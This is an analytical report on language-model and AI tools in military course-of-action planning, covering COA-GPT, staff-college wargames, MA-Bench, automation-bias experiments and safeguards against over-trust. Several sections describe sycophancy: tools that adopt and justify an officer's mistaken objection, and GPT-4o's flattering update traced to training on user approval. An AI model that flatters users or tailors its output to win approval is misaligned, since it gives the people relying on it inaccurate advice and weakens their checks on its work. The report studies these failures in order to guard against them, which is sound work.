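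Each average came from 50 runs, ten for each of five plans. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so ten runs of one plan give nearly the same result, and the 50 runs provide little more evidence than five independent ones. A gap of 3.4% could easily be due to chance.

COA-GPT's clearest advantage over reinforcement learning was that it needed less preparation. The best earlier agent had trained on 112,000 simulated battles and would have needed retraining if the terrain or forces changed. COA-GPT needed only a new description of the mission and wrote a plan in seconds.

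Even after both comments, COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the agents or the expert did. Goecks and Waytowich suggest this was because it gave each unit a single command at the start, while the others could redirect their units throughout the battle. The expert, playing with a mouse and keyboard, lost the fewest units and destroyed the most. Because the expert controlled the whole battle and COA-GPT wrote only the opening orders, the experiment can't show which was the better planner.

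### From StarCraft to Fort Irwin

A companion paper, *Re-Envisioning Command and Control* (McDowell, Novoseller and colleagues, 2024), described a longer-term aim of building software that would develop and analyse COAs at the same time, and that officers would correct by speaking, sketching or moving units in a virtual sandbox. Some of this now exists, such as COA-GPT's shared map. According to the Army Research Laboratory, by July 2026 researchers could also swap components without rebuilding the system.

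The laboratory took COA-GPT to Fort Irwin, California, for an exercise that ran from 17 to 29 July. COA-GPT was one of more than 90 technologies, concepts and formations that around 10,000 participants were trying out, according to DVIDS's *Project Convergence Capstone 6 begins, advancing Army experimentation*. The laboratory's announcement, published during the exercise on 24 July, does not name the language model or give any results, so the 2024 experiment is still the main public evidence on how good COA-GPT's plans are.

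### Where officers use language models

Officers at staff colleges and in headquarters have mostly used language models for other parts of planning. In the 2024–25 academic year, a small number of students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College had access to one during four planning exercises. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that the students used it most in mission analysis and less in later steps, when they tended to ask each other instead.

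Students also used the model more outside their own specialties. An artillery officer was much keener on it when the exercise made him a supply or information planner. In the largest exercise, where many students worked in their own fields, they often found its answers redundant. This makes sense because a novice gains more from general knowledge than an expert does. But officers were also less able to spot the model's mistakes outside their specialties, where they relied on it more.

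The 3rd Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used several AI tools in April 2026 during a realistic exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana. Three of its staff officers described the work for the Modern War Institute. The tools pulled tasks and deadlines out of the division's order, drafted parts of the mission analysis and kept timelines consistent as the plan changed. One tool turned a transcript of the plans officer's 20-minute talk at the map into a draft order within half an hour. Another generated awkward questions, such as what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through 30 minutes early. The staff produced three complete brigade orders in about 23 hours each, which the officers consider much faster than most brigades manage.

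An Army air assault brigade developed its courses of action by hand. Its commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters that language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space" (Breaking Defense, *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, 2026). A better model would resolve that objection, but his staff officers argued that the commander and staff should decide where to concentrate force and how much risk to take, however good the software is.

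### Calculation, maps and memory

The US Army War College had reported similar problems a year earlier. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long war game in May 2025 with Donovan, a Scale AI product. When players asked for a movement time, Donovan guessed instead of calculating it. It also could not reason about geography, which made its movement times even less reliable. It failed to recall earlier rounds unless users managed its memory. The programme that paid for the licences could not pay for further development, so Donovan did not improve.

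A march time shows how easily a guess can mislead. The time for a whole column to complete a route is

T = (D + L) ÷ v

where D is the length of the route, L the length of the column and v its speed. On the invented brigade's 12-kilometre forest track, the first vehicle takes 72 minutes at 10 km/h. If there are 100 vehicles, each 8 metres long with 50-metre gaps between them, the column is nearly 6 kilometres long and the last vehicle arrives about 35 minutes after the first. An answer of 72 minutes would look reasonable, but much of the force would still be in the forest.

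Donovan was running GPT-4o in July 2025, according to Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) in *AI Command and Staff*. OpenAI released that model in May 2024, so the War College's findings may have little bearing on current models.

Newer tools still make calculation errors. In April 2026, the 101st's staff caught travel times that were wrong by 30 to 60 minutes, as well as invented control measures and phase lines in the wrong order. The officers do not say which models they used. How developers build a tool probably matters as much as the model inside it, because a language model can hand a calculation to ordinary software. At a War College war game described in War Room (2024), a tool that was not generative AI calculated that a mechanized battalion would need about six hours to drive from a port to its objective, which led a Marine officer to propose changing the plan.

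Officers have found ways around the weakness with maps. In the nine-turn wargame at the Army's Command and General Staff College in November 2025, students laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map so they could give the model positions as text, according to Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (2026). Bell's remark suggests that the tools his brigade had in 2026 still had the weakness, but he was giving his judgement as a commander and had not tested it. Someone would have to give current models real terrain and compare their plans with officers' plans to settle the question for those models.

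Memory has improved more clearly. The model in the November wargame could take in 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at once. When it reached the limit, officers had to give it the background again. Another group at the college used a model that could take in a million tokens. However, a larger memory doesn't guarantee consistent answers over a long session. Boyce, Nagl and Wheaton (2026) reported in *Can AI Pass the US Army War College?* that four newer models all passed the War College's oral examination in early 2026. But Gemini's answers became repetitive by the third question, and Grok's shrank to bullet points after about 20 minutes. The examiners questioned the models by voice, and Gemini's speech also became garbled, so technical faults may explain part of the decline.

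The broadest recent test covers mission analysis, the step in which the Marine students used their model most. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 recent models ten invented crises, each with 10 to 12 planning documents, and marked their briefs against 1,257 requirements written by experts. The best model met 62% of them. Across the models, the pass rate was 58% for points stated in a single document, 49% for points that combined several facts and 33% for judgements the models had to infer. Setting the models to reason for longer made no consistent difference.

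At least 60% of the missed requirements were omissions, and fewer than 2% were clearly incorrect or unsupported statements. Each brief also contained about four specific mistakes, such as treating an unconfirmed report as fact. No human staff took the test, so nobody knows whether officers would score above or below 62%. A 3,000-word limit also lowered the scores. Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, although the results do not make its planning tools look good. The published scores do not include separate results for calculation or map reading.

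### Correction within a session

Officers correct a draft by reading it and telling the tool what is wrong, which works well for visible mistakes but less well for omissions. In the November wargame, officers took 60 to 90 seconds to check each turn. They made the enemy more lethal when the model underestimated missile salvos, and they stopped supply units from moving without orders. The model also found a fuel shortage in the sixth turn that the supply planners had missed. The article, written by instructors and students at the college, reports that groups using AI identified 40% more risks and branches than groups working by hand, but it does not explain how these were counted.

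Omissions in a draft are much harder to notice. In a War College exercise in July 2025, Army strategists wrote policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Neither the strategists nor Donovan mentioned Taiwan. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models are by design unable to reason about unprecedented situations. A single omission is weak support for that, and the models in MA-Bench did make about a third of the judgements that appeared in none of their documents. The exercise is better evidence of a narrower problem, which is that an officer can keep revising a plan with a tool and never fix an omission that both missed.

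Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user, makes correction even less reliable. If an officer raises a mistaken objection, a sycophantic tool will adopt it and justify it. The COA-GPT experiment used only sensible comments, so it did not show how the model would respond to a bad one. Military writing about this is sparse. Noll and McConnell, in *Designing AI Integration*, suggest standing rules for the model to curb sycophancy and a running scratch pad to preserve context. Clearer evidence comes from outside the military. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering and agreeable. Staff officers differ from people asking a chatbot for personal advice, but Donovan was running a version of the same model that summer.

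A separate simulation offers some protection, because its results do not depend on whether the officer will like them. If her change makes the plan worse, the score should fall. The staff college's wargame lacked this protection because a language model also decided the outcome of each turn.

To check whether corrections help, a staff can save each version of a plan with the comment that led to it, the officer's name, and the scores before and after. It can also occasionally enter a deliberately bad comment, such as an order to send tanks over the farm bridge, and record whether the tool flags the problem. If scores often fall after comments and the tool has never flagged one, officers should not treat its agreement as evidence that a comment is sound.

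### Rerunning until the tool agrees

Suppose everyone on the brigade staff knows that the commander prefers the northern road, and the tool ranks it second. An officer could raise the weight on speed, lower the estimate of enemy artillery, drop an unlikely enemy plan or reword the prompt. There may be a good argument for each change. If each attempt has an independent one-in-five chance of putting the road first, at least one of eight attempts will succeed with probability

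1 − 0.8⁸ ≈ 0.83

The commander then sees what looks like independent support for the road. The same habit in science is called p-hacking, where researchers try one analysis after another until they get the result they wanted. A sycophantic model makes this easier, because an officer who mentions the commander's preference in the prompt may need fewer attempts.

Rerunning a plan can also be good practice, as a second wargame at the Command and General Staff College shows. In Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making*, an instructor and two students describe a turn in which three friendly companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model left the friendly force with 75% of its strength and the enemy with 40%. The officers thought this too optimistic and asked for the reasoning. The model's answer relied on full air and artillery support, while the officers had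 assumed, without saying so, that support would be weak. They ran the turn again with different levels of support:

| Artillery | Air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The reruns exposed a hidden assumption, and the officers reported all four results. They also concluded that the model's original reasoning was sound, but the table shows only that losses rose when support fell, as anyone would expect. A staff that disliked the attack could have reported only the 55% result.

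The same officers found that detailed prompts favoured their own side, while simpler prompts gave results they considered far more realistic. If "realistic" meant close to what they already expected, choosing prompts this way would build their expectations into every later turn. Running both kinds of prompt on a historical battle and comparing the results with the known losses would be a better test.

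Neither wargame shows how often staffs rerun a plan to get the answer they want. A log of every run, including the discarded ones, would show this. For each run, an officer would record what changed and why before seeing the result. The commander could then see, for example, that the road plan ranked first in 3 of 11 runs, instead of seeing only the last run. If the runs stop as soon as the staff's preferred plan ranks first, the commander has reason to ask why.

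### Training on what officers accept

Retraining a tool on the recommendations that officers accepted may not improve it. Officers may accept a plan because it is good, but also because it looks familiar or because they have little time before a briefing.

Suppose half the tool's plans are bold and half are cautious, and the two kinds do equally well in battle. Officers accept 60% of the bold plans and 40% of the cautious ones. If the retrained tool proposes each kind in proportion to its share of the accepted plans, 60% of its next plans will be bold. Each round of retraining multiplies the ratio of bold to cautious plans by 1.5, so after five rounds 88% will be bold. The overall acceptance rate will have risen from 50% to 58%. A vendor could present this increase as progress, although the plans would be no better.

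Military evidence for this loop consists of proposals. McDowell and colleagues envisage officers giving feedback on several courses of action to teach the system which features they prefer. In one scene they imagine, a soldier highlights part of a plan and says "good", "bad" or "fix that". With Donovan, by contrast, AI vendors struggled to get any useful feedback from operational users, according to Wilcox and Pfaff.

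The better evidence again comes from the consumer chatbot, GPT-4o. OpenAI traced its excessive agreeableness partly to an extra training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users had rewarded answers they liked, and the model learned to produce more of them.

A tool's output can also influence its later work without retraining. In an Army staff exercise described in Small Wars Journal, officers fed the model's summaries back to it as reference material. By the third day it was forecasting the enemy's order of march and objectives five days ahead, which the article calls the most significant discovery of the exercise. But if the first day's summary had put an enemy regiment on the wrong road, later summaries could have repeated the mistake because they drew on the first. The summaries also grew from about three pages to an average of 20, so officers had far more text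 to check for errors.

Staffs can guard against this by labelling machine-written text in their reference files. To detect the effects of retraining, they need to record which version of the tool made each recommendation and why the officer accepted or rejected it. They can also keep 20 old planning problems out of the training data and test every new version on them. If the share of bold plans rises from 50% to 88% while the simulated results stay flat, retraining has fitted the tool to officers' preferences.

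### Plans that start from the same draft

Even a tool that never changes can make a headquarters' plans more alike. If every planning group begins with the tool's first draft, each will probably spend its time adjusting that draft instead of looking for a different idea.

A War College game on 18 July 2025 shows the first part of this process. Instructors had discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start, but the team asked it for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. The plan looked valid but ignored resource limits, and the players took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one of them answered, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf write that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay. They acknowledge that their evidence is anecdotal. It shows one team sticking to a poor first draft, but doesn't show several teams producing similar plans.

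There is only indirect evidence that different groups would get similar drafts. In the War College's oral examinations, Claude gave nearly identical first answers when two panels asked it the same question, though these answers were not maneuver plans. The COA-GPT plans' scores also varied less after the two comments, but every plan had received the same instructions. Nobody has published a comparison of many staffs' plans with and without a tool.

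If the effect is real, the main danger is predictability, since the brigade's northern road scored well only when the enemy defended the forest track. Wilcox and Pfaff complain that the military gets the same models high school students use for their reports. An enemy could therefore give a similar model the same map and an estimate of the brigade's forces, and get a plan close to the brigade's first draft. Officers who sketch their own plan before asking the model for one would be harder to predict.

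Staffs can check whether plans are becoming more similar by saving each first draft along with the final plan. A simple measure is the share of units that have the same route and task in two plans. If eight out of ten units match, the similarity is 0.8. A high figure proves little by itself, because anyone planning for a valley with one road will produce similar plans. Staff colleges could make the fairest comparison, since many groups there work on the same scenario. If groups planning by hand had an average similarity of 0.4 and groups starting from the tool's draft had 0.7, the tool would be the likely cause. Comparing the saved drafts with the final plans would then show how much the officers had left unchanged.

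## Over-trust in recommendations and how to guard against it

Over-trust, also called automation bias, means accepting a recommendation that the available evidence or one's own judgement should have led one to reject. The War College player who defended a flawed plan because the machine had approved it made this error. Under-trust means rejecting or ignoring a recommendation that is better than one's own plan. Either error could make the invented brigade's river crossing fail, so anyone designing a safeguard against one should check how much more likely it makes the other.

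### Why officers accept bad recommendations

Staffs often lack the time to check a recommendation. Suppose the brigade's tool recommends a plan at 1:00 a.m. and the commander wants advice at 1:30. Tracing one battalion's route on the map takes ten minutes, and the plan moves three battalions, the artillery and a supply column. The officers will check the parts they have time for and hope the rest is sound.

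The recommendation also comes with a precise-looking number. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* reports an experiment in which people had to accept or reject an automated diagnosis of a network's performance, and could look up information about the network first. The more confident the system appeared, the more often people accepted its diagnosis, including when it was wrong, and the less information they examined. This behaviour is sensible if a system's confidence follows its accuracy, but an efficiency score of 64.2 isn't a statement of confidence.

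Problems are also harder to notice when checking a finished plan than when making one. An officer who draws a route has to look at every junction to decide where to go next, while someone who receives the finished route can see that it reaches the river and move on without examining the junctions.

A tool's good record can also lead officers to over-trust it. A tool that is right 95% of the time has about a 36% chance of making 20 good recommendations in a row, and one that is right 80% of the time has a 33% chance of making five. Officers who check every recommendation in such a run and find no errors will reasonably check less the next time. But failures tend to cluster, and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that AI systems are prone to fail in settings that differ meaningfully from their training data. A tool's record in exercises on familiar ground is therefore weak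 evidence of how it will perform in the first week of a war somewhere else.

The experiments show that not looking hard enough is only part of the reason people accept bad advice, although all four explanations suggest it as the cause.

### Pilots and the gap between two storms

An airline crew with a storm on its route has a small planning problem that shares some features with the brigade's. The forecast is uncertain, and the crew must choose which side of the storm to go round. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, built three versions of a planning program and gave each to ten airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. In the sketching version, pilots drew routes by clicking on navigation points, and the computer filled in fuel, arrival times and altitudes. The constraints version also let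 them set limits on turbulence and rain and ask for the shortest route within those limits. The automatic version had all these features and also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem. Every pilot worked through the same four flights.

The program looked for efficient routes and treated the weather forecast as certain. On the third flight, from Cheyenne to San Antonio, it therefore made a brittle recommendation. The route ran east through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, very close to the forecast position of an intense storm cell. Summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two might have merged. One of the ten pilots with the sketching version chose this route, as did three with the constraints version and four with the automatic version.

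With ten pilots per version, chance alone would produce a gap as large as one against four about 30% of the time, so the experiment can't establish how much the automatic suggestion raised the risk. It gives better evidence of how the pilots went wrong, because they thought aloud as they worked.

Nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version worked out routes on more than one side of the storms, compared with five of those with the sketching version and three of those with the constraints version. Several of the pilots with the automatic version produced a western route, saw moderate turbulence forecast for the last third of it, rejected it for that alone, and fell back on the eastern route already suggested on the screen. They never examined the eastern route as critically. One pilot who chose it said afterwards that he would prefer the western one.

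The first flight shows how drawing a route can help pilots notice a risk. All 30 pilots went north of a storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took the one it offered, while six of the ten who had to sketch their own stayed farther from the storm. Building the route one leg at a time had led those six to zoom in on the point where the shorter route turned close to the bad weather, and to wonder what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the pilots who could get a computer route checked it on the national map, where it looked fine. Layton and colleagues admitted that they had not predicted this result because they, too, had overlooked the uncertainty in the forecast.

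Every route the pilots chose on the first flight was reasonable. On the second, the pilots who sketched did worse. Four of them flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer, and three of those four had never looked at the wind display. Nineteen of the other 20 pilots went north. Sketching didn't guarantee safety. One pilot came up with the dangerous eastern route on the third flight without any suggestion, and another flew so far around the storms that he used 24% more fuel than necessary.

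On the fourth flight, pilots disagreed for good reasons. The shorter route passed north of a storm that was drifting northeast. A third of the pilots went south instead, using about 2% more fuel and taking three minutes longer, because they thought the extra margin was worth it. Layton and colleagues saw no objective way to say who was right. An officer who rejects the top-scoring plan may likewise be making a different trade between speed and losses rather than under-trusting the adviser.

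Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, reported on the same 30 pilots and 27 airline dispatchers. They concluded that seeing a suggestion early can change how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. If this also happens in a headquarters, having an officer make the final decision offers less protection than it seems to, because the tool may already have influenced the judgement he uses to check it.

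### The enemy plan missing from the list

In *Weasel*, Hayes, Larson and Ravinder looked for the same effect in military planning. Weasel is a program that lists possible enemy plans. An analyst enters the enemy's likely position, its units and the rules it will probably follow, such as covering every approach, and the program generates every arrangement of units that fits. The designers intended FOX-GA to use these lists, so an enemy plan missing from Weasel's list would also be missing from the simulated battles used to score a friendly plan.

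The test involved 18 members of the US Air Force and Army, five of whom counted as experts because they had served at least six years. Each person worked on three scenarios, using a different method for each. In one method, they listed enemy plans by hand and then chose between their own list and Weasel's. In another, they listed plans by hand and could revise their list after seeing Weasel's. In the third, they saw Weasel's list from the start. Two evaluators scored the lists from 1 to 10, and their scores agreed closely.

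Weasel helped the 13 less experienced people considerably but hardly changed the experts' scores. The experts' lists were clearly better than the other group's when neither group used Weasel, but the two groups' scores no longer differed significantly when both used it.

Hayes and colleagues chose one scenario that Weasel handled badly. Weasel's four enemy plans left out every arrangement in which the enemy covered all the approaches. Average scores did not fall when people used Weasel, but five of the 18 repeated the omission after seeing its list (one sentence of the paper gives the number as three), while only one made the same mistake when working by hand. Three of the five who repeated it were experts. The numbers are too small to show that experts are more at risk, but experience did not always prevent the mistake.

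Four of the five people who made mistakes had made their own list before they saw Weasel's, so Hayes and colleagues found no sign that working by hand first protects people. But two of the three methods began with work by hand, so most of the mistakes would have come from those methods anyway. If equal numbers used each method on this scenario, the rates were 4 in 12 for people who worked by hand first and 1 in 6 for people who saw Weasel's list first, which is too few people to tell the rates apart.

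Hayes and colleagues suggest that an incomplete list of enemy plans may be less dangerous than a single risky route. That is plausible if the list only gives an analyst ideas, but it is less reassuring if a staff simulates its own plans against that list alone, because the enemy may use a plan that isn't on it.

Familiarity with AI may affect over-trust separately from experience of the task. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports an identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public, and identifying something is much simpler than judging a brigade plan. Still, the pattern is a reason to worry that staff officers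 who have had only a half-day course on a new tool will trust it too much.

### Pairs who removed the enemy

The airline program and Weasel both gave people faulty output. But in a US Army study, officers got the wrong answer from a wargaming program because they gave it convenient inputs.

Leddo, O'Connor and colleagues (1996), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty and Time Stress*, asked active-duty officers to recommend a course of action for a mechanized infantry division ordered to attack. Some worked alone, and others worked in pairs of one operations officer and one intelligence officer. About half received two aids, one that organized the intelligence on enemy units and a wargaming program that predicted casualties and how far the front line would move.

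The opening briefing led the officers to expect a full-strength enemy tank army in a different sector, but it was in fact moving into theirs. With the tank army present, the enemy was close to having three times the division's strength. Leddo and colleagues therefore judged that the division should defend. These are the results for everyone except the five who declined the aids they were offered:

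| | Found the tank army | Chose to defend |
|---|---|---|
| One officer, no aids | 1 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| One officer with aids | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Pair, no aids | 5 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Pair with aids | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

The pairs with aids found the tank army most often, but all of them recommended an attack. Many had removed some enemy forces from the wargame, reasoning that those units would not help defend against that particular attack. The program then predicted success. This is the habit of rerunning a tool until it gives the desired result, observed in a controlled experiment. Officers who had missed the tank army never ran the wargame with it included, although they might have suspected that the briefing was out of date.

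The officers could work for as long as they liked, so time pressure does not explain the result. Neither does a lack of alternatives, since officers with aids considered an average of 4.3 courses of action, compared with 1.8 for those without. Those who used the aids said they had assumed the output was valid.

One scenario and 17 pairs are not much evidence, and which answer counts as right depends on how the researchers applied doctrine. But the difference between the pairs is large. The single pair that declined the aids chose to defend. Even if it is counted as an aided pair, the comparison is one in nine against seven in nine, a gap that chance would produce less than 2% of the time.

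Leddo and colleagues suspect groupthink, in which a group ignores uncertainty and comes to feel invulnerable, and suggest the wargame made it worse. Groupthink would explain why officers working alone with the same program did not all attack, but not why the pairs without aids were so cautious, which surprised the researchers too.

An organisation can also teach its people to defer to a machine. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, CSET, 2024) presents case studies of drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, the different ways Airbus and Boeing divide control between pilot and aircraft, and the US Army's Patriot air defence system compared with the Navy's Aegis. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The two services had similar technology, but the Army had trained its crews to rely on the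 automatic mode, while the Navy kept people more closely involved. Case studies like these can't measure how common automation bias is, but they suggest that a headquarters should look at its own rules and training before blaming an individual officer for trusting the tool.

### When rejecting the advice is the mistake

A naval experiment found serious errors in the other direction. In *Empirical Evaluation of a Decision-Analytic Aid* (Christen and Samet, 1980), 24 experienced intelligence analysts read a series of reports on two invented crises and chose one of four alert levels after each report. Twelve of them used a program that calculated an alert level from their own estimates of probability and their own judgements of how serious each mistake would be.

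The program's recommendations were right 51.6% of the time, while the analysts using it were right only 38.4% of the time. The analysts accepted about two-thirds of its recommendations. When they overrode one, they usually picked a milder alert level, and this led to a correct decision only once. The recommendations were based only on the analysts' own estimates, so the analysts were mostly rejecting what followed from those estimates.

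The scoring somewhat exaggerates the analysts' error. Christen and Samet counted only the highest alert as correct when an attack was coming and only the lowest when it was not, so any level in between counted as a mistake. The program was also much more useful when an attack was coming. In those crises, analysts with the program made the correct decision 67% of the time and those without it 20%. When no attack was coming, the figures were 10% and 40%. The analysts had told the program that being caught unprepared would be far worse than preparing for an attack that never came, so it recommended high alerts. Some of their reluctance to follow it may have been a sensible response to a program that gave too much weight to the risk of being caught unprepared.

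Since both errors are possible, a staff needs to count them together. Suppose a tool makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right. When officers override a right recommendation, their own plan turns out well half the time. When they override a wrong one, their plan turns out well 60% of the time. Three staffs check the same 100 recommendations:

| | Staff X | Staff Y | Staff Z |
|---|---|---|---|
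| Right recommendations accepted | 76 | 72 | 62 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 15 | 6 | 16 |
| Good plans after overriding a right one | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Good plans after overriding a wrong one | 3 | 8.4 | 2.4 |
| Total good plans | 81 | **84.4** | 73.4 |

Staff X accepts 76 good plans. It overrides 4 right recommendations and 5 wrong ones, which yields 2 and 3 more good plans respectively, for a total of 81. Staff Y rejects more right recommendations than X, but it also rejects 14 of the 20 wrong ones and ends with 3.4 more good plans than X. Staff Z accepts 78 recommendations, as many as Y, but chooses them almost at random and ends with 11 fewer good plans than Y. The acceptance rate alone therefore cannot show which staff checks recommendations better.

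In general, with these success rates,

good plans = 80 − 0.5r + 0.6c

where r is the number of right recommendations the staff rejects and c is the number of wrong ones it catches. A staff that accepts everything gets 80, so X's checking has gained it a single plan. Perfect checking would give 92, and rejecting everything would give 52. A staff has to catch at least five wrong recommendations for every six right ones it throws away, or it would do better not to check at all.

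Published acceptance rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. Aerospace America reports that dispatchers at Alaska Airlines accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, a route-planning program, during a six-month trial that began in mid-2020. The dispatchers may have caught many poor suggestions or ignored many good ones. The airline then signed a multiyear contract, so it evidently thought the accepted suggestions were worth paying for.

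Checking also takes time. If Y spends 20 minutes longer than X on each recommendation, it spends about 33 extra hours on 100 of them and gains 3.4 good plans, or about ten hours per extra good plan. A commander might gladly spend that time before an attack that could lose hundreds of soldiers, but not before moving a supply dump. If nearly all the gain came from 30 recommendations for unusual ground or an unfamiliar enemy, the staff could check only those closely and spend about three hours per extra good plan.

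### Safeguards, their evidence and their cost

The most natural safeguard is for officers to plan before they see the recommendation, but the evidence for it is weaker than its reputation suggests. Hayes and colleagues cite the flight-planning research as showing that people copied fewer bad routes if they explored the problem first. But the pilots who had to sketch routes themselves never received a suggested one, so the experiment compared having advice with having none. In Weasel's own test, four people copied the omission even though they had worked by hand first.

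Making a complete plan by hand would take hours and cancel much of the benefit of having the tool. A sketch, in which each officer marks a main route and writes down the fact most likely to make it fail, might take 15 minutes. Nobody has tested this short version with a planning staff, but it is probably still worth using because it takes little time and also makes the brigade's plans harder for an enemy to predict. However, an officer who has just chosen a route may defend it against a better idea.

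Layton and colleagues propose showing several options together, such as the best route on each side of the storm, so that people have to look at the data to choose. For the brigade, that would mean showing the best plan along the road next to the best plan through the forest. The tool has already simulated both, so the only extra work is reading, perhaps ten minutes for each extra plan. The proposal is reasonable but speculative. Layton and colleagues warn that people may fixate on the options displayed and fail to notice a better one that the computer missed, which is roughly what happened with Weasel's list of four. The Army pairs also show that considering more options is not enough if the officers test all of them against a weakened enemy.

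Another approach is to have the officer make the plan and the software criticize it. A report by Defence Research and Development Canada describes programs that take a description of the problem and the user's partial or finished solution, and return a critique. They can work with limited knowledge, which makes them suitable for open-ended problems where nobody could program in everything that matters, or where people are unwilling to give up the decision. For example, a program could detect that the bridging trucks arrive after the infantry without being able to work out how to win the battle.

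This arrangement should reduce over-trust, since there is no recommended plan to accept. Hayes and colleagues note that the flight-planning researchers suggested it as a remedy for brittle advice but did not test it. The critique takes seconds, but the staff must first produce a plan, so this approach saves much less time than a tool that generates one. It can also create false confidence. If the critique doesn't mention the farm bridge, officers may assume the bridge passed the check when the map data has no weight limit for it. A critic should therefore list what it checked as well as what it found.

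Displaying a tool's assumptions does not always stop users from over-trusting it. Weasel showed its fixed rules on the screen, and its users also had a one-page list of them on paper, but five people still copied its mistake. Hayes and colleagues leave open whether the display helped anyone understand the program's limits. A long list of assumptions takes perhaps ten minutes to read, and a busy officer will probably skip it by the third night.

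Planners can act on uncertainty more easily when the display shows how it could affect the plan. Leddo and colleagues suggest highlighting the missing tank army on the screen, along with its effect on each course of action. They cite earlier research in which training about bias, combined with graphic displays of uncertainty, made people less likely to draw strong conclusions from weak evidence. If someone removed a known enemy unit from a run, a wargaming tool could automatically repeat the run with the unit included and show both results. With a fast simulator this takes seconds. The comparison would have shown the Army pairs the effect of leaving the units out, which was where they went wrong, although they had a reason for doing so and might have given it again.

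A plain confidence figure is riskier. In the network experiment, people examined less information when the system displayed high confidence, so a figure that is too high will discourage the staff from checking when they most need to. An error range calculated from repeated runs covers only chance variation between those runs, and the staff should label it as such.

Instructors can also plant errors in the recommendations that officers see in training. None of the experiments with pilots, Weasel or the Army pairs tried this, so the case for it rests mostly on common sense. Someone who has only seen the tool succeed has no practice in catching its failures. CSET recommends related measures, including thorough training in a tool's limits, examinations for people involved in lethal operations, regular certification of units and a record of incidents. Its summary gives no measurements of how much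 these help, but the record of incidents would at least give instructors realistic errors to plant.

Testing how well a staff catches errors takes considerable training time, though that is easier to find than time in battle. An instructor might prepare 100 recommendations and plant faults in 20 of them. At 15 minutes each, the staff would need 25 hours to review them. If it caught 14 of the 20 faults, its estimated catch rate would be 70%, give or take about 20 points. Planting faults in half of 40 recommendations would give the same 20 faults in ten hours, but officers who learn to expect a fault every other time may reject good advice back at their headquarters. Instructors should count wrongly rejected plans as well as missed faults. They should also include omissions among the faults, since those are harder to spot than an impossible march time.

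Finally, the commander can assign one officer to argue against the recommendation. That officer needs a definite task, because having a second person in the room is not enough. In the Army pairs, the intelligence officer helped build the case for attacking. Leddo and colleagues describe a question-and-answer technique from earlier work, which they think software could also carry out. The questioner asks for the reasons behind a choice, draws out the assumptions, and has the decision maker think of cases where those assumptions fail and work out how each would affect the decision. Leddo and colleagues did not test whether the technique would have changed the pairs' minds.

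At the brigade, this would take one officer about half an hour. The challenger should also get a few simulation runs of his own and be allowed to put back any enemy unit the planners removed. In the Army scenario, a single run with the tank army included would have predicted that the attack would fail. The commander should ideally hear that result before the staff presents its recommendation, because a captain may not volunteer it once the colonel has said he likes the plan.

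## What officers must still judge and who is responsible

Once the challenger finishes, the invented brigade's commander has to choose a plan. The tool recommends the forest track, with a score of 64. Before he approves it, he and his staff must judge whether the plan fits the mission, whether its risks are acceptable, whether the enemy might do something the tool never simulated, and whether the expected harm to civilians is lawful. Better software could take over part of this work, but people must do the rest, however capable the software becomes, because someone must have the authority to decide and answer for the result.

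### Mission, risk and the enemy

Understanding the mission is mostly a technical problem. The models in MA-Bench often failed to infer what was left unstated, but later models will probably do better. But even a better model couldn't settle an ambiguous order. Suppose the division wants the crossing by dawn, and scouts report that the enemy has mined the bridge. The brigade could clear the bridge, which would take until noon, or seize a nearby ford that tanks can't cross. The order doesn't cover this choice, so an officer has to ask the division which it would prefer. A tool could flag the ambiguity and draft the question, but the answer amounts to a new order, which only the division's commander can give.

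The tool can estimate that the brigade loses more than a fifth of its strength in 8% of runs of the forest plan. Someone with the authority to put those soldiers in danger then has to accept that risk, just as someone has to set the weights in the scoring rule. If the division has ordered the brigade to stay fit for another battle in two days, the brigade commander may need permission to accept it. In their October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, Richards and Arrington propose smaller headquarters and want AI to do much more of the staff's work, but they would still leave decisions about risk to the commander.

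Governments can change limits on what AI may do without any advance in technology. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing the change. According to Bloomberg News' *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the new text envisages "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Currently, a person initiates them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The doctrine covers targeting, not maneuver plans, but a government could make the same change for planning.

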